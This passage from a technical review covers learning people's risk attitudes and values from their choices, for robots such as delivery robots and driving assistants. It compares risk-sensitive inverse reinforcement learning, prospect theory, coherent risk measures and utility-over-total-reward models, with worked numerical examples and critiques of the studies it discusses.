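Driver 2, the most cautious of the drivers Singh and colleagues describe in detail, stayed about six car lengths back. The risk-sensitive learner inferred that this driver treated the chance of braking as between about 0.5 and 0.85. When the gap shrank below four car lengths, it correctly predicted with a probability of 0.89 that the driver would brake, while the risk-neutral learner favoured paths that closed the gap further. The risk-neutral learner did clearly better in four segments, where the risk-sensitive learner predicted that the driver would brake earlier or change speed less than they did. Singh and colleagues attribute this to slight overfitting and point out that the cars were five to six lengths apart each time, so the mistakes came when little was at stake.

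Driver 4 followed at about three car lengths and had an envelope with no marked bias. The two learners predicted this driver about equally well, as expected for someone close to risk-neutral. For driver 3, the risk-neutral learner predicted sideways movement slightly better.

The improvement for driver 5 is harder to interpret. The learned envelope gives the leader's braking a very low probability and leaves the leader's acceleration highly uncertain. Singh and colleagues link that uncertainty to the driver's habit of braking in advance to keep a safe distance. But fear of a collision should raise the probability given to the leader's braking. The inferred values also changed, and the weight on falling too far behind rose from 0.23 under the risk-neutral learner to 0.64. The envelope may therefore predict well without measuring what this driver feared.

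The comparison also allows a simpler explanation, that the drivers may have minimised expected cost under mistaken beliefs about the probabilities. The risk-neutral learner had to use the true probabilities, which the drivers never saw. In the gap example, a driver who minimises expected cost but wrongly believes that the leader brakes 60% of the time keeps the same 6 metres as a driver whose envelope extends up to 60%. Driver 2's whole range lies above the true 0.3, which fits a mistaken belief at least as well as caution about a correct one. A third learner that fitted a single distribution to each driver would have shown how much the envelope adds.

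The sideways results also make it unlikely that aversion to collisions explains all of the improvement. Singh and colleagues say that the danger came mainly from the leader's changes of speed, and that the two learners were comparable sideways, where all errors were below half a metre. Yet the average percentage improvement was about the same in both directions, 10.6% for the distance behind the leader and 11.0% sideways.

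### The earlier study with a rare slowdown

Majumdar and colleagues' original experiment was closer to the problem of rare losses. Ten people used a joystick to follow a leader that had a 2.5% chance of slowing sharply at each manoeuvre. With 30 manoeuvres a minute, nearly half of all one-minute runs would contain no such slowdown. Some participants pulled back just before each new manoeuvre and closed the gap afterwards, while others stayed close throughout.

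The risk-sensitive learner, which used the pruning method here, predicted the distance behind the leader better for eight of the ten people, by as much as 30%. It did somewhat worse for one person who was close to risk-neutral (an average error of 3.9 against 3.4) and much worse for another (11.6 against 5.6). For the second person, the envelope still covered nearly every distribution after pruning.

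That failure occurs because the program starts with all distributions. Until the data rule some of them out, it predicts that the person cares only about the worst possible outcome. In the gap example, it would predict that a driver it has never seen will keep a gap of 10 metres. This default is cautious if the robot copies the person, but it can be dangerous if the robot relies on the person to keep their distance.

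### Coherent measures and CPT

When the odds are stated, a coherent risk measure can't represent someone who likes long shots. In the maze game described earlier, 12 of 17 players gave up a certain reward of 2 for a 5% chance of 25. Suppose a person would make that trade for any one of 20 equally likely tickets, each paying 25 if drawn. Every distribution in that person's envelope would have to give each ticket a probability of at least 8%, because 8% of 25 is 2. This is impossible, since the 20 probabilities would add up to at least 160%. CPT can represent this person because it weights each ticket separately, when the person considers that ticket alone.

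Translation invariance rules out a reference point. A person with a loss aversion of 2.25 who treats probabilities as stated refuses an even chance of losing 10 seconds or saving 20. So does a person whose envelope lets the worse outcome have a probability of up to 69%. If the robot is already 30 seconds ahead of schedule, the same gamble becomes a choice between a sure saving of 30 seconds and an even chance of saving 20 or 50. The loss-averse person now sees no losses and accepts, but the other person still refuses. A coherent learner trained on the loss-averse person's first choice would therefore predict the second one incorrectly. As with the expected-utility learner, a separate feature for lost seconds would help only while the reference point stayed fixed.

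A CPT learner makes different mistakes about a person with a coherent risk measure. Someone who judges by the CVaR at 10% refuses a 10% risk of a bump however large the saving, because the worst tenth of cases then consists entirely of bumps. Under the standard CPT formulas, a large enough saving always outweighs the risk, so the learner would wrongly predict that the person would accept such a saving. The learner also cannot accurately describe the people in Ellsberg's experiment, who act as if red and black were each less than 50% likely.

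Coherent risk measures have a computational advantage over CPT. If the cost is convex in the action for each outcome, the worst expected cost over an envelope is also convex, so a robot that plans with simple dynamics can find the best action without getting stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. CPT does not guarantee this.

In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) combine a gain-loss function based on prospect theory with coherent risk measures. Singh and colleagues object that this method requires the designer to choose the risk measure and the form of the utility function in advance. In *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) don't require coherence, so their class of measures includes value-at-risk and measures of spread, which they consider part of how people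 judge risk in practice. Their program starts with a finite list of candidate measures and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule as a person chooses between pairs of portfolios, allowing for mistakes. But the costs in these questions are known sums of money, so the method doesn't have to separate the person's attitude to risk from their values.

*Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments* (Suresh, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct comparison of the models in a robotics setting. Suresh and colleagues asked 82 people, mostly engineers or engineering students at a university, to imagine shopping for a delivery service during the COVID-19 pandemic. In each of nine scenarios, participants ranked three paths: a slow one past few sick shoppers, a fast one past more, and one in between. The researchers report that CPT described these choices better than CVaR, and that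 most people did not follow the expected risk.

Suresh and colleagues measured how far each person's choices were from a risk-neutral, a risk-averse and a risk-insensitive pattern. The score for CVaR was the smaller of the first two distances, and the score for CPT was the smallest of all three, so CPT could never score worse than CVaR. CPT's better average therefore shows that some people were closest to the risk-insensitive pattern, which a cautious measure like CVaR can't produce. It doesn't show that a CPT model fitted to a person's earlier choices would predict their next choice better than a CVaR model would.

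The participants also filled in a standard questionnaire about how much they enjoy taking risks, and their answers did not correlate with the paths they chose. A robot would therefore learn little about which path to take by asking its user whether they are cautious.

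## Risk attitudes over sequences of decisions

In most of the studies so far, each choice stood alone. But many tasks consist of a series of choices whose rewards add up, and a person's next choice can depend on what they have already gained or lost. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) give the example of a choice between a guaranteed 50 euros and a gamble that pays either 150 euros or nothing. They expect most people to take the 50 euros if they have earned nothing yet, and to gamble if they already have 1,000 euros.

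A square-root utility for money produces this pattern. Suppose the gamble pays 150 euros 40% of the time (an invented figure). For a person with no money, the safe option has a utility of √50, or 7.1, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.4 × √150, or 4.9. If the person already has 1,000 euros, the safe option has a utility of √1050, or 32.40, and the gamble 0.4 × √1150 + 0.6 × √1000, or 32.54. The person then prefers the gamble, because it pays more on average and the utility curve is nearly straight around 1,000 euros.

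A model whose policy depends only on the current state can't represent this change in choice, because the state and the two actions are the same both times. The multi-step coherent-risk model of Singh and colleagues has the same limitation, since money in hand adds the same amount to the value of both options. Some curved utilities, such as the exponential utility −exp(−ax), don't produce the pattern either. Money in hand multiplies the exponential utility of both options by the same factor, so the choice stays the same.

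### Utility of the total reward

Lazzati and Metelli assume that the person chooses the policy π that maximises

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

where r₁ to r_H are the rewards at each of H steps and U is an increasing utility function. The rewards describe the task, and U describes the person's attitude to risk. A straight U gives the usual risk-neutral model, and the shape of U matters only when outcomes are uncertain. In a four-step problem that they construct, the best policy that ignores past rewards falls 0.5 short of the best policy overall, on a utility scale from 0 to 4.

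Skalse and Abate's theorem, described earlier, rules out reproducing a curved U with a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The way around it is to enlarge the state:

1. The planner adds the running total to the state, so "at the choice with 0 euros" and "at the choice with 1,000 euros" become two different states.
2. It sets every reward to zero except the last, which it replaces with U(total).
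3. It solves the new problem with ordinary planning methods, since the expected sum of the new rewards is exactly the expected utility of the total.

The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so the planner rounds the rewards to a grid. In Lazzati and Metelli's experiment, every reward is a multiple of 10 euros and the total can't exceed 5,000, so 501 possible totals per state are enough and the rounding doesn't change any reward.

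This method requires a known reward, because without it nobody can compute the running total, and the state would have to include the person's whole history. Lazzati and Metelli therefore take the reward as given and learn only U. They regard learning both as the most interesting problem and leave it to future work.

### How much the demonstrations reveal

Even a perfect record of someone's behaviour in one environment usually fits many utility functions. For example, if utility is scaled so that U(0) = 0 and U(150) = 1, a person who starts with nothing and takes a safe 50 over a 40% chance of 150 shows only that U(50) is at least 0.4. Values of 0.45 and 0.58 both fit that choice, but if the chance of winning rises to 50%, the person would gamble if the value is 0.45 and take the 50 if it is 0.58.

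Lazzati and Metelli prove that such failures can occur whenever a new environment has different transition probabilities or different rewards. They also show that even in the original environment, a plan that is almost ideal under one utility that fits can be at least 1 unit worse than the best plan under another, on a scale from 0 to H.

A robot that only has to imitate someone in a familiar environment can avoid the problem by copying their actions directly. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that direct copying did moderately well on simulated control tasks where the expert was a program trained to achieve a high CVaR. A method that assumed the expert was maximising expected reward did poorly. But the robot can't tell from the copied actions what the expert would do in an unfamiliar environment.

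Demonstrations from several environments narrow the range. If the same person takes the safe 50 when the gamble has a 40% chance of winning, but gambles when the chance is 55%, U(50) must lie between 0.40 and 0.55. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the utility becomes unique if the learner sees every optimal policy for every possible combination of transition probabilities and rewards, provided there are at least three states, two actions and two steps. No real data set is nearly that complete, so the theorem shows only that enough variety would solve the problem.

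### Two learning algorithms

Their first algorithm, CATY-UL, tests a proposed utility function. For each environment, it computes the highest achievable expected utility and subtracts the expected utility of the person's behaviour. It accepts the function if the sum of these gaps is below a threshold.

The second, TRACTOR-UL, searches for a utility function that fits the person's choices. It starts with a guess, computes the best plan under that guess and compares the plan's totals with the person's. For example, if the plan ends with 1,000 euros more often than the person does, the algorithm lowers U(1000), and if less often, it raises U(1000). It then adjusts U so that the curve never decreases or becomes too steep, and repeats. The result is the average of all the guesses.

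Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with enough data, their algorithm's result nearly fits the demonstrations. Their bound on the number of updates this takes grows with the fourth power of the number of steps, so a task twice as long may need 16 times as many updates. The bound does not depend on the number of states or actions, and simulations with up to 1,000 states agreed with this, though each update takes longer in a larger environment. When they ran the algorithm on one real participant's answers, the learned utility curves had similar shapes, but their positions depended on the first guess, as expected when many utilities fit.

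### Fifteen players and a five-step game

The participants were 15 members of a laboratory who knew all the rules of the game. Each player starts at the second of four levels and makes five moves. Staying put pays 30 euros at the second level, 100 at the third and 500 at the top. Grabbing pays double but carries a 20% chance of dropping a level. Climbing pays nothing and succeeds a third of the time.

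In the game, a player who stays put four times and then grabs earns 180 euros for certain. A player who follows the risk-neutral strategy climbs during the early moves and earns about 797 euros on average, but ends up with 120 euros or less in about 30% of games.

Lazzati and Metelli asked each participant what they would do in 33 situations, which differed in the level, the number of moves left and the money earned so far. Ten of the 15 participants gave answers that depended on the money. This is evidence against models that ignore history, but weak evidence for any particular replacement. A participant who gave one careless answer would also count as history-dependent, and so would someone who became more cautious with more money.

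They then compared four utility functions, scoring each by the percentage of the best achievable expected utility that a participant's choices gave up, so lower is better. One of the functions came from separate questions in which each participant said what chance of winning 5,000 euros would be as good as a smaller guaranteed sum.

| Utility function | Average of 15 | Participant 8 | Participant 10 | Participant 11 |
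|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (risk-neutral) | 28% | 62% | 56% | 1% |
| Square root (cautious) | 13% | 30% | 25% | 1% |
| Square (risk-seeking) | 45% | 91% | 88% | 1% |
| Participant's own answers | 22% | 34% | 2% | 1% |

The square root has the best average, but the score favours it for a reason unrelated to risk. Someone who gives up 28% of a sure amount of money gives up only 15% of its square root (√0.72 is 0.85) and 48% of its square, close to the reported averages of 13% and 45%. A utility function almost flat above zero would score well for nearly anyone who avoided ending with nothing. A fairer test would measure how well each function predicts answers the learner has not seen.

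The utilities from the separate questions are more informative because they were not fitted to the game. They fitted better than the linear utility for ten participants and worse for three. The fit was almost perfect for participant 10, but for participant 2 the misfit was 76%, against 58% for the linear utility. So a person's attitude to a single gamble sometimes carries over to a sequence of decisions, but a robot can't rely on this. All four functions fitted participant 11's choices equally well, so a single environment can't always distinguish between them.

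### A risk attitude at every step

Ratliff and Mazumdar's *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* instead models the person as a *Q-learning* agent, a standard kind of reinforcement learner that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. After each action, an ordinary Q-learner computes its surprise, which is the reward it received plus the estimated value of its new situation, minus its old estimate. It then adds a fraction of this surprise to the old estimate.

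The risk-sensitive version passes the surprise through a gain-loss function first. If disappointments count 2.25 times as much as pleasant surprises, the estimate settles below the average. For example, a shortcut with an even chance of saving 20 seconds or losing 10 saves 5 on average. The estimate z settles where 20 − z = 2.25 × (z + 10), at about −0.8, so the agent avoids the shortcut.

In Ratliff and Mazumdar's model, the reference point is the agent's own expectation, which matters when a loss reliably leads to a later gain. Suppose a detour adds 10 seconds now and is certain to save 10 later. An agent that applied loss aversion to each reward separately would value the detour at −22.5 + 10 = −12.5. The agent in the model expects the later saving, so it is not surprised and values the detour at zero.

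To fit the model, Ratliff and Mazumdar use these estimates as the values in the Boltzmann formula and adjust the gain-loss function by gradient descent to maximise the likelihood of the observed actions. The usual power function is infinitely steep at zero, so they add a small constant to make the slope finite. The search can also get stuck at a local optimum, so they start it from several random points and keep the best result.

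They tested the method on simulated agents with known rewards, in a grid world where a move went in the intended direction 93% of the time. From 1,000 recorded paths per agent, the program learned policies whose average distance from the true ones was at most 0.047, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. When the program used an exponential function but the agent had a prospect-style one, the average distance was 0.054, compared with 0.015 when the program used the right type. Even with the wrong type, it correctly predicted the agent's most likely path.

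In the second test, a passenger in Washington, D.C. decides every few minutes whether to take a ride at the current price or wait. The prices and travel times came from real Uber data, but the passengers were simulated. The learned policies were again close to the true ones, with average distances of at most 0.013. The test shows that the program can fit a passenger who follows the model, but it doesn't show that real passengers follow it. Both tests also compare policies in the environment where the program learned, so neither shows that the program found the right risk attitude.

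### Two corridors

The two approaches give different results when a gamble is repeated. Suppose the robot will pass two corridors and can take the shortcut described above in each. One person applies a loss aversion of 2.25 to each surprise, while another applies it to the total time saved or lost on the trip. The second person fits Lazzati and Metelli's model if U has a kink at the expected arrival time.

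The first person refuses both shortcuts, because each is worth −0.8. The second person would refuse a single shortcut, because its value is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 22.5, or −1.25. But two shortcuts give a 25% chance of saving 40 seconds, a 50% chance of saving 10 and a 25% chance of losing 20. Their combined value is 10 + 5 − 11.25, or 3.75, so this person takes both.

The second person's choice in the last corridor also depends on what happened in the first corridor. If the robot is exactly on time, they refuse the shortcut. If it has already saved 20 seconds, they accept, because even the bad outcome leaves the trip ahead of schedule. If it has already lost 10 seconds, they also accept, for the chance of catching up. A learner that assumes the wrong one of the two models will mistakenly infer that a person who accepts the second shortcut has little loss aversion.

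Neither paper tests which description fits people better. That probably depends on the task, since someone with a train to catch has a reason to judge the trip as a whole.

### What a curved utility can't explain

A model that applies a utility function to the total reward still maximizes expected utility, so no utility curve can reproduce the overweighting of rare events. The separate questions in Lazzati and Metelli's experiment show what happens when a learner fits a curve anyway. Someone who values money linearly but weights probabilities by Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 function would find 500 euros as good as a 3% chance of 5,000, because they treat 3% as 10%. They would find 2,000 euros as good as a 46% chance of 5,000, because they treat 46% as 40%. With U(5000) set to 1, the method records U(500) as 0.03 and U(2000) as 0.46 instead of 0.10 and 0.40. The fitted curve makes this person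 look risk-seeking over small sums and risk-averse over larger ones, although their utility for money is linear.

Curvature also explains ordinary caution about small stakes poorly. Rabin (2000) proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* that if a curved utility of wealth explains even slight caution about modest stakes, it implies absurd caution about large ones. In a simple version of the argument, a person refuses an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11, whatever their wealth.

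1. The $11 above their current wealth must be worth less to them than the $10 below it. Because the curve flattens as wealth rises, a dollar must lose at least a eleventh of its value for every $21 of extra wealth.
2. The value of further dollars therefore shrinks geometrically. All possible winnings together, however large, are worth at most 21 × 11 = 231 times the value of one dollar today.
3. In the other direction, each dollar lost hurts more than the last. A loss of $168 (eight blocks of $21) hurts at least 240 times as much as the value of one dollar today.
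4. The person must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $168 or winning a billion.

Exponential utility gives an equally strange result. Rabin cites Hansson's (1988) example of a person with this utility function who is indifferent between a certain $7 and an even chance of $21. Solving for the function shows that $7 gives this person 38% of the utility of unlimited wealth, so they prefer the $7 to a 35% chance of any prize, however large.

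A learner that sees only small gambles could fit such a curve well and then make absurd predictions about large ones. A gentler curve avoids those predictions but doesn't capture the caution about small gambles. Under square-root utility, a person with 1,000 euros would accept an even chance of losing 10 euros or winning about 10.05. This utility can't describe someone with the same wealth who turns down the gamble when the possible win is 11 euros.

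One reply is that the theorem concerns utility of *wealth*. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) reports an argument by Cox and Sadiraj that expected utility of *income* avoids the problem. Someone who judges each gamble by the change it brings can refuse the same small bet at any level of wealth without having to refuse every large one. Economists disagree about whether this successfully defends expected utility. The axioms don't specify what the outcomes are, so a utility of changes can satisfy them. But prospect theory also measures outcomes as changes from a reference point.

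This reply partly protects Lazzati and Metelli's model, because U applies to the total within one task, and that total starts again from zero in the next. The designer still has to decide whether a task is one trip, a day of deliveries or a month, and that decision affects predictions in the same way as the choice of a reference point. Within a single long task, the theorem still applies to a person who refuses the same small gamble at every running total.

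Dropping linearity in probabilities may not be enough to avoid the problem. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to general theories that depart from expected utility. A reference point that moves with the person's situation helps. Someone with a loss aversion of 2.25 who always measures gains and losses from their current wealth will refuse to risk losing $10 to win $11 at any wealth, but will risk losing $168 to win anything above $378.

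Ratliff and Mazumdar's agent behaves this way at each step, but its choice can't depend on whether it already has 1,000 euros. A utility function over the total allows that dependence but doesn't account well for the small gambles. A planner could add the reference point to the enlarged state along with the running total, but the learner would then need to know when a person's reference point changes.

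## Which choices separate values from risk attitudes

Every model so far has one part for what the person values and another for how they treat risk. With some questions, the learner can't separate these parts, however many answers it collects.

### Questions that leave a tie

Suppose the delivery robot's user compares options that each have only one possible bad outcome, such as a 1% chance of a bump and a certain delay of 4 seconds. If nothing happens, the value is zero, so CPT values each option at w(p)·v(x). If w and v are both raised to the same positive power, with the power applied to the size of a loss and the minus sign kept, every option's value is raised to that power too. This preserves the order of the values, so the ranking of the options doesn't change.

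Two invented users, Anna and Ben, show the problem. Anna treats probabilities as stated, and assigns a penalty of d to a delay of d seconds and 100 to a bump. Ben's penalties and probability weights are the square roots of Anna's, so he assigns √d to the delay and 10 to the bump, and treats a 1% chance as 10%. A 1% risk of a bump has a weighted penalty of 0.01 × 100 = 1 for Anna and 0.1 × 10 = 1 for Ben, so both consider it as bad as a one-second delay. They will agree on every choice between a certain delay and a risk of a bump.

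The difference matters if a designer wants the robot to keep each user's values but treat a 1% chance as 1%. For Anna, the robot would still accept a delay of up to one second to avoid the risk. For Ben, the risk would now count as 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so the robot would accept a delay of only a hundredth of a second.

The original corridor question has the same defect, although its gamble has two nonzero outcomes. If waiting is the reference point, the person squeezes past when w⁺(1 − p)·v(g) is larger than w⁻(p)·|v(bump)|, where g is the time saved. Raising all four functions to the same power doesn't change which side is larger. This is why a learner could fit the shortcut answers almost perfectly by using a curved value function for time and leaving the probabilities unweighted.

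A choice between a certain loss and a gamble between two losses can distinguish Anna from Ben. One such gamble has a 1% chance of a bump and otherwise a delay of 4 seconds. It is as bad for Anna as a certain delay of 4.96 seconds, since 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96. It is as bad for Ben as a certain delay of 7.84 seconds, since 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × √4 = 2.8, and 2.8² = 7.84. If the alternative is a certain delay of 6 seconds, Anna takes the gamble and Ben takes the delay. Their choices differ because the gamble now adds two weighted losses, and raising each part of a sum to a power is not the same as raising the whole sum to that power.

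Without such questions, the learner can separate Anna from Ben only by relying on the assumed choice noise or the assumed formulas. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, Anna prefers the 1% risk to a 4-second delay 95% of the time and Ben only 73%. But if Ben's β is 3, he also prefers it 95% of the time, and the learner needs other pairs to distinguish them. For a delay of 2.25 seconds, the model predicts 78% for Anna and 82% for Ben with β = 3, and the learner would need several hundred answers to tell those rates apart.

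Even that requires the noise to act on differences in value. If people's errors depend on the ratio of two costs instead, raising all costs to a power has exactly the same effect as changing β, and even unlimited data could not distinguish the two.

A program that assumes the 1992 weighting function will also find a single answer, because any power of that function has a different form. The answer is then unique because of the assumed formula, not the data. A common version of Prelec's function has a second parameter that multiplies the exponent. Any power of this version has the same form, so more than one answer again fits the choices equally well.

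### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

So far, the learner has known that the user follows CPT. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what it could learn without any such assumption. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

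Any reward function fits the person's observed behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward and does what the person does. Whatever the robot then does, its loss under at least one of these reward functions is at least half the worst possible loss. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the planner can account for the new behaviour too.

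A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They find three absurd explanations that are among the simplest:

- The person values nothing, and their planner just lists what they do.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and always takes the largest immediate reward.
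- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and always takes the smallest immediate reward.

The proof is that running any correct explanation reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each absurd explanation is only a few lines longer than that description.

Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If Ben hates bumps and usually gets what he wants, we can explain his choices equally well by saying that he loves bumps and always chooses as if he hated them, which adds only two minus signs to the explanation.

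The length of a program depends on the programming language, so these results hold only for languages that can express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also don't prove that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They conjecture it, arguing that any realistic account of human bias needs a lot of detail. For instance, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

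The learner therefore needs what they call *normative assumptions*, which behaviour alone can't supply. Several are available, each with a cost.

The designer can assume a form for the planner, such as CPT. This rules out the absurd explanations in advance, and questions with two losses can then separate Anna from Ben. If the form is wrong, the learned reward will be wrong too. Assuming a form also doesn't determine whether loss aversion is part of what a person values or a mistake in pursuing it.

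Another option is to measure the planner in a task where the reward is known, such as a game for points, and then use it in other tasks. Skalse and Abate note that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical challenges. The method also assumes that people treat risk the same way in both tasks.

Evidence about how a person reached a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and be judging the odds from the cards, or she may want him to win and believe from his confident manner that he will. Since she calls in both cases, evidence of how she judged the odds could help identify her goal. Similarly, a robot could ask what chance of a bump the user had in mind, but it would have to assume that the user's answer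 reflects a real belief.

People can't fully separate their values from their risk attitudes by judging their own choices. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

### Measuring values without knowing the weights

If the designer accepts CPT, they can use the *trade-off method* to measure how a person values outcomes, whatever that person's probability weights. Wakker and Deneffe published the method in 1996 in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*.

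Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes, and there is a 25% chance that the lift is broken. The new route delays the robot by 4 seconds if the lift works and x₁ seconds if it is broken. The old route delays it by 9 seconds if the lift works and 16 if it is broken. The user says what value of x₁ would make the two routes equally good. In the next question, that answer replaces the 16 and the user gives x₂, and so on.

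Write c(d) for the cost of a delay of d seconds and π for the weight the user gives to the broken lift. The first answer means that

π·c(x₁) + (1 − π)·c(4) = π·c(16) + (1 − π)·c(9)

Rearranging gives

π·[c(x₁) − c(16)] = (1 − π)·[c(9) − c(4)]

The second answer gives the same equation with c(x₂) − c(x₁) in the brackets on the left. The right-hand side hasn't changed, so the two left-hand sides are equal, and dividing both by π leaves

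c(x₂) − c(x₁) = c(x₁) − c(16)

The step from x₁ to x₂ is therefore exactly as bad for the user as the step from 16 to x₁, for any nonzero π. The table shows how Anna, Ben and Cleo would answer. Cleo has the same costs as Ben but treats probabilities as stated.

| User | Weight on the 25% chance | Start | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 25% | 16 | 31 | 46 | 61 |
| Ben | 50% | 16 | 25 | 36 | 49 |
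| Cleo | 25% | 16 | 49 | 100 | 169 |

Anna's answers go up by 15 each time, so every extra second matters equally to her. The steps between answers get longer for Ben and Cleo, so each extra second matters less to them. Ben's and Cleo's answers differ because their weights differ, but the square roots of their answers rise in even steps (4, 5, 6, 7 for Ben and 4, 7, 10, 13 for Cleo), so the learner finds the same cost function for both. Raising that function to a power would make those steps unequal, so these answers break the tie from the beginning.

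For the weights to cancel, a broken lift must always cause the longer delay on both routes, because CPT weights depend on how the outcomes rank. The outcomes must also be all losses or all gains. Finally, the user's estimate of how likely the lift is to be broken must stay the same, although nobody has to know what that estimate is.

Once the learner knows the costs, it can measure the weight a person gives each probability by asking one more question per probability. Suppose Ben considers a bump as bad as a certain delay of 100 seconds, which is six of his steps above 16 seconds. He considers a 1% chance of a bump, with a 16-second delay otherwise, as bad as a certain delay of 21.2 seconds. This is 0.6 of a step above 16 seconds, so his weight on the 1% chance is 0.6 / 6, or 10%. Anna would answer 16.8 seconds, which gives a weight of 1%.

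Wakker and Deneffe contrast their method with comparing gambles such as "X with probability p, otherwise nothing". They say that this alternative reduces the effect of distorted probabilities but doesn't remove it. The joint-power tie shows why, since every gamble in it has only one nonzero outcome.

Experiments tested the trade-off method on students, medical residents and researchers. In one, people imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and chose between operations that would give them different numbers of years to live. Starting from 6 years, their answers averaged 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. If people maximised expected utility, an even chance of 6 or 31.5 years would be about as good as 17.0 years for certain, but on average participants considered it as good as 15.2 years for certain. Twenty participants were also offered a gamble between the longest survival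 and 6 years, and said what chance of the longest survival would make it as good as getting their own first answer for certain. The average was 54%, while expected utility predicts 25%.

In a second experiment, which used money, values curved about as much as they had for years of life, but the departures from expected utility were smaller. The average answer was 36% in the question where expected utility predicts 25%. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that people are more cautious about their lives than about money because they depart further from expected utility, not because their values curve more. This counts against measuring someone's probability weights in a game for points and then applying them to choices about collisions.

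All these choices were hypothetical, and the trade-off questions always came first. Of 81 participants, 16 kept the same difference between every answer and the next, which makes their values look linear even if they aren't. Errors also accumulate because each question builds on the previous answer. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the ninth answer is three times as large as in the first.

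### Learning from uncertain decisions

Robots often have to learn from decisions that people make anyway. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that a robot can learn more about a person's preferences from these decisions when the person is unsure of the facts. In one of their examples, someone must decide whether to quarantine a traveller. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, nobody would quarantine the traveller, so a robot can't learn from the decision how the person weighs freedom against public health. If the traveller has symptoms and no test result, people with different priorities will decide differently.

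Their analysis covers decisions with two options, one of which turns out to be right. Suppose a user decides whether the robot should stop at a blind corner. A needless stop costs c, failing to stop when someone is coming costs 1 − c, and the right decision costs nothing. A user who minimises expected cost stops when the probability that someone is coming is at least c. The learner has to find this threshold from situations for which it has that probability.

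Laidlaw and Russell prove that log(2/δ) / (p_c·ε) decisions are enough to find c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, where p_c measures how often the chance falls near the threshold. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 369 decisions are enough to find c to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. If situations near the threshold are a tenth as common, the bound is ten times as large. When the right decision is always obvious, p_c is zero and no number of decisions is enough to find c.

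The result also covers some people who decide badly. In another example, an emergency doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate when deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the information the doctor uses is known in advance, the same number of decisions is enough. Otherwise, the number needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the proof requires further conditions.

Laidlaw and Russell assume expected utility and leave prospect theory to future work. Under CPT, the decisions they study have the same defect as the bump-or-nothing questions. Stopping leads to either a needless stop or no loss, and going on leads to either a bump or no loss. If the user stops whenever the chance of a bump is at least 5%, an expected-utility learner concludes that a bump is 19 times as bad as a needless stop (0.95 / 0.05). With the 1992 CPT weights for losses, the same threshold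 means that a bump is only 7.6 times as bad. Decisions under uncertainty reveal a trade-off that decisions under certainty hide, but that trade-off depends on both the user's values and their risk attitude.

A learner that can choose its questions needs far fewer of them. If it always asked about the middle of the remaining range, it could find the threshold to within a percentage point after seven error-free answers. But Laidlaw and Russell prefer observed decisions, partly because people may act differently from how they answer abstract questions.

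*Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* combines the two approaches by having the robot create informative situations. It builds on the pruning method for coherent risk measures described earlier, in which many cuts are redundant because they run in nearly the same direction as previous ones. The robot drives the car in front, so it can influence which cut comes next. For each possible manoeuvre, it simulates many responses by the human driver and computes the direction of the cut each response would produce. It then favours manoeuvres whose cuts would differ most in direction from earlier useful ones.

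The researchers compared this with random manoeuvres on six simulated systems, running each method 30 times on each system. The active learner's predictions improved faster and varied less between runs. The researchers also tried it on people in a driving simulator, but without a controlled comparison, because drivers changed their style between runs. Instead, they checked whether the method would have favoured the manoeuvres that proved informative in one continuous run. At the most informative moment for one driver, it would have chosen the right manoeuvre with a probability of 42%, which is weak support because choosing at random among the three manoeuvres gives 33%.

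The method also assumes that the driver's risk envelope stays fixed, though the researchers acknowledge that people adapt to what they observe. Active questioning makes this worse, because a leader that brakes more often to learn about the driver also teaches the driver to expect braking.

### When people judge the decision

The regret-based model mentioned earlier assumes that people who compare clips judge the robot's decisions. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that the usual model favours someone who buys a lottery ticket and happens to win. In their model, the regret of an action is

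regret = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

V*(s) is the expected reward from state s if the robot acts as well as possible from then on. Q*(s, a) is the expected reward if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. A clip's regret is the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over its actions, and people prefer the clip with less regret, with the usual logistic noise. Good or bad luck doesn't affect regret, because V* and Q* are both averages over what could happen.

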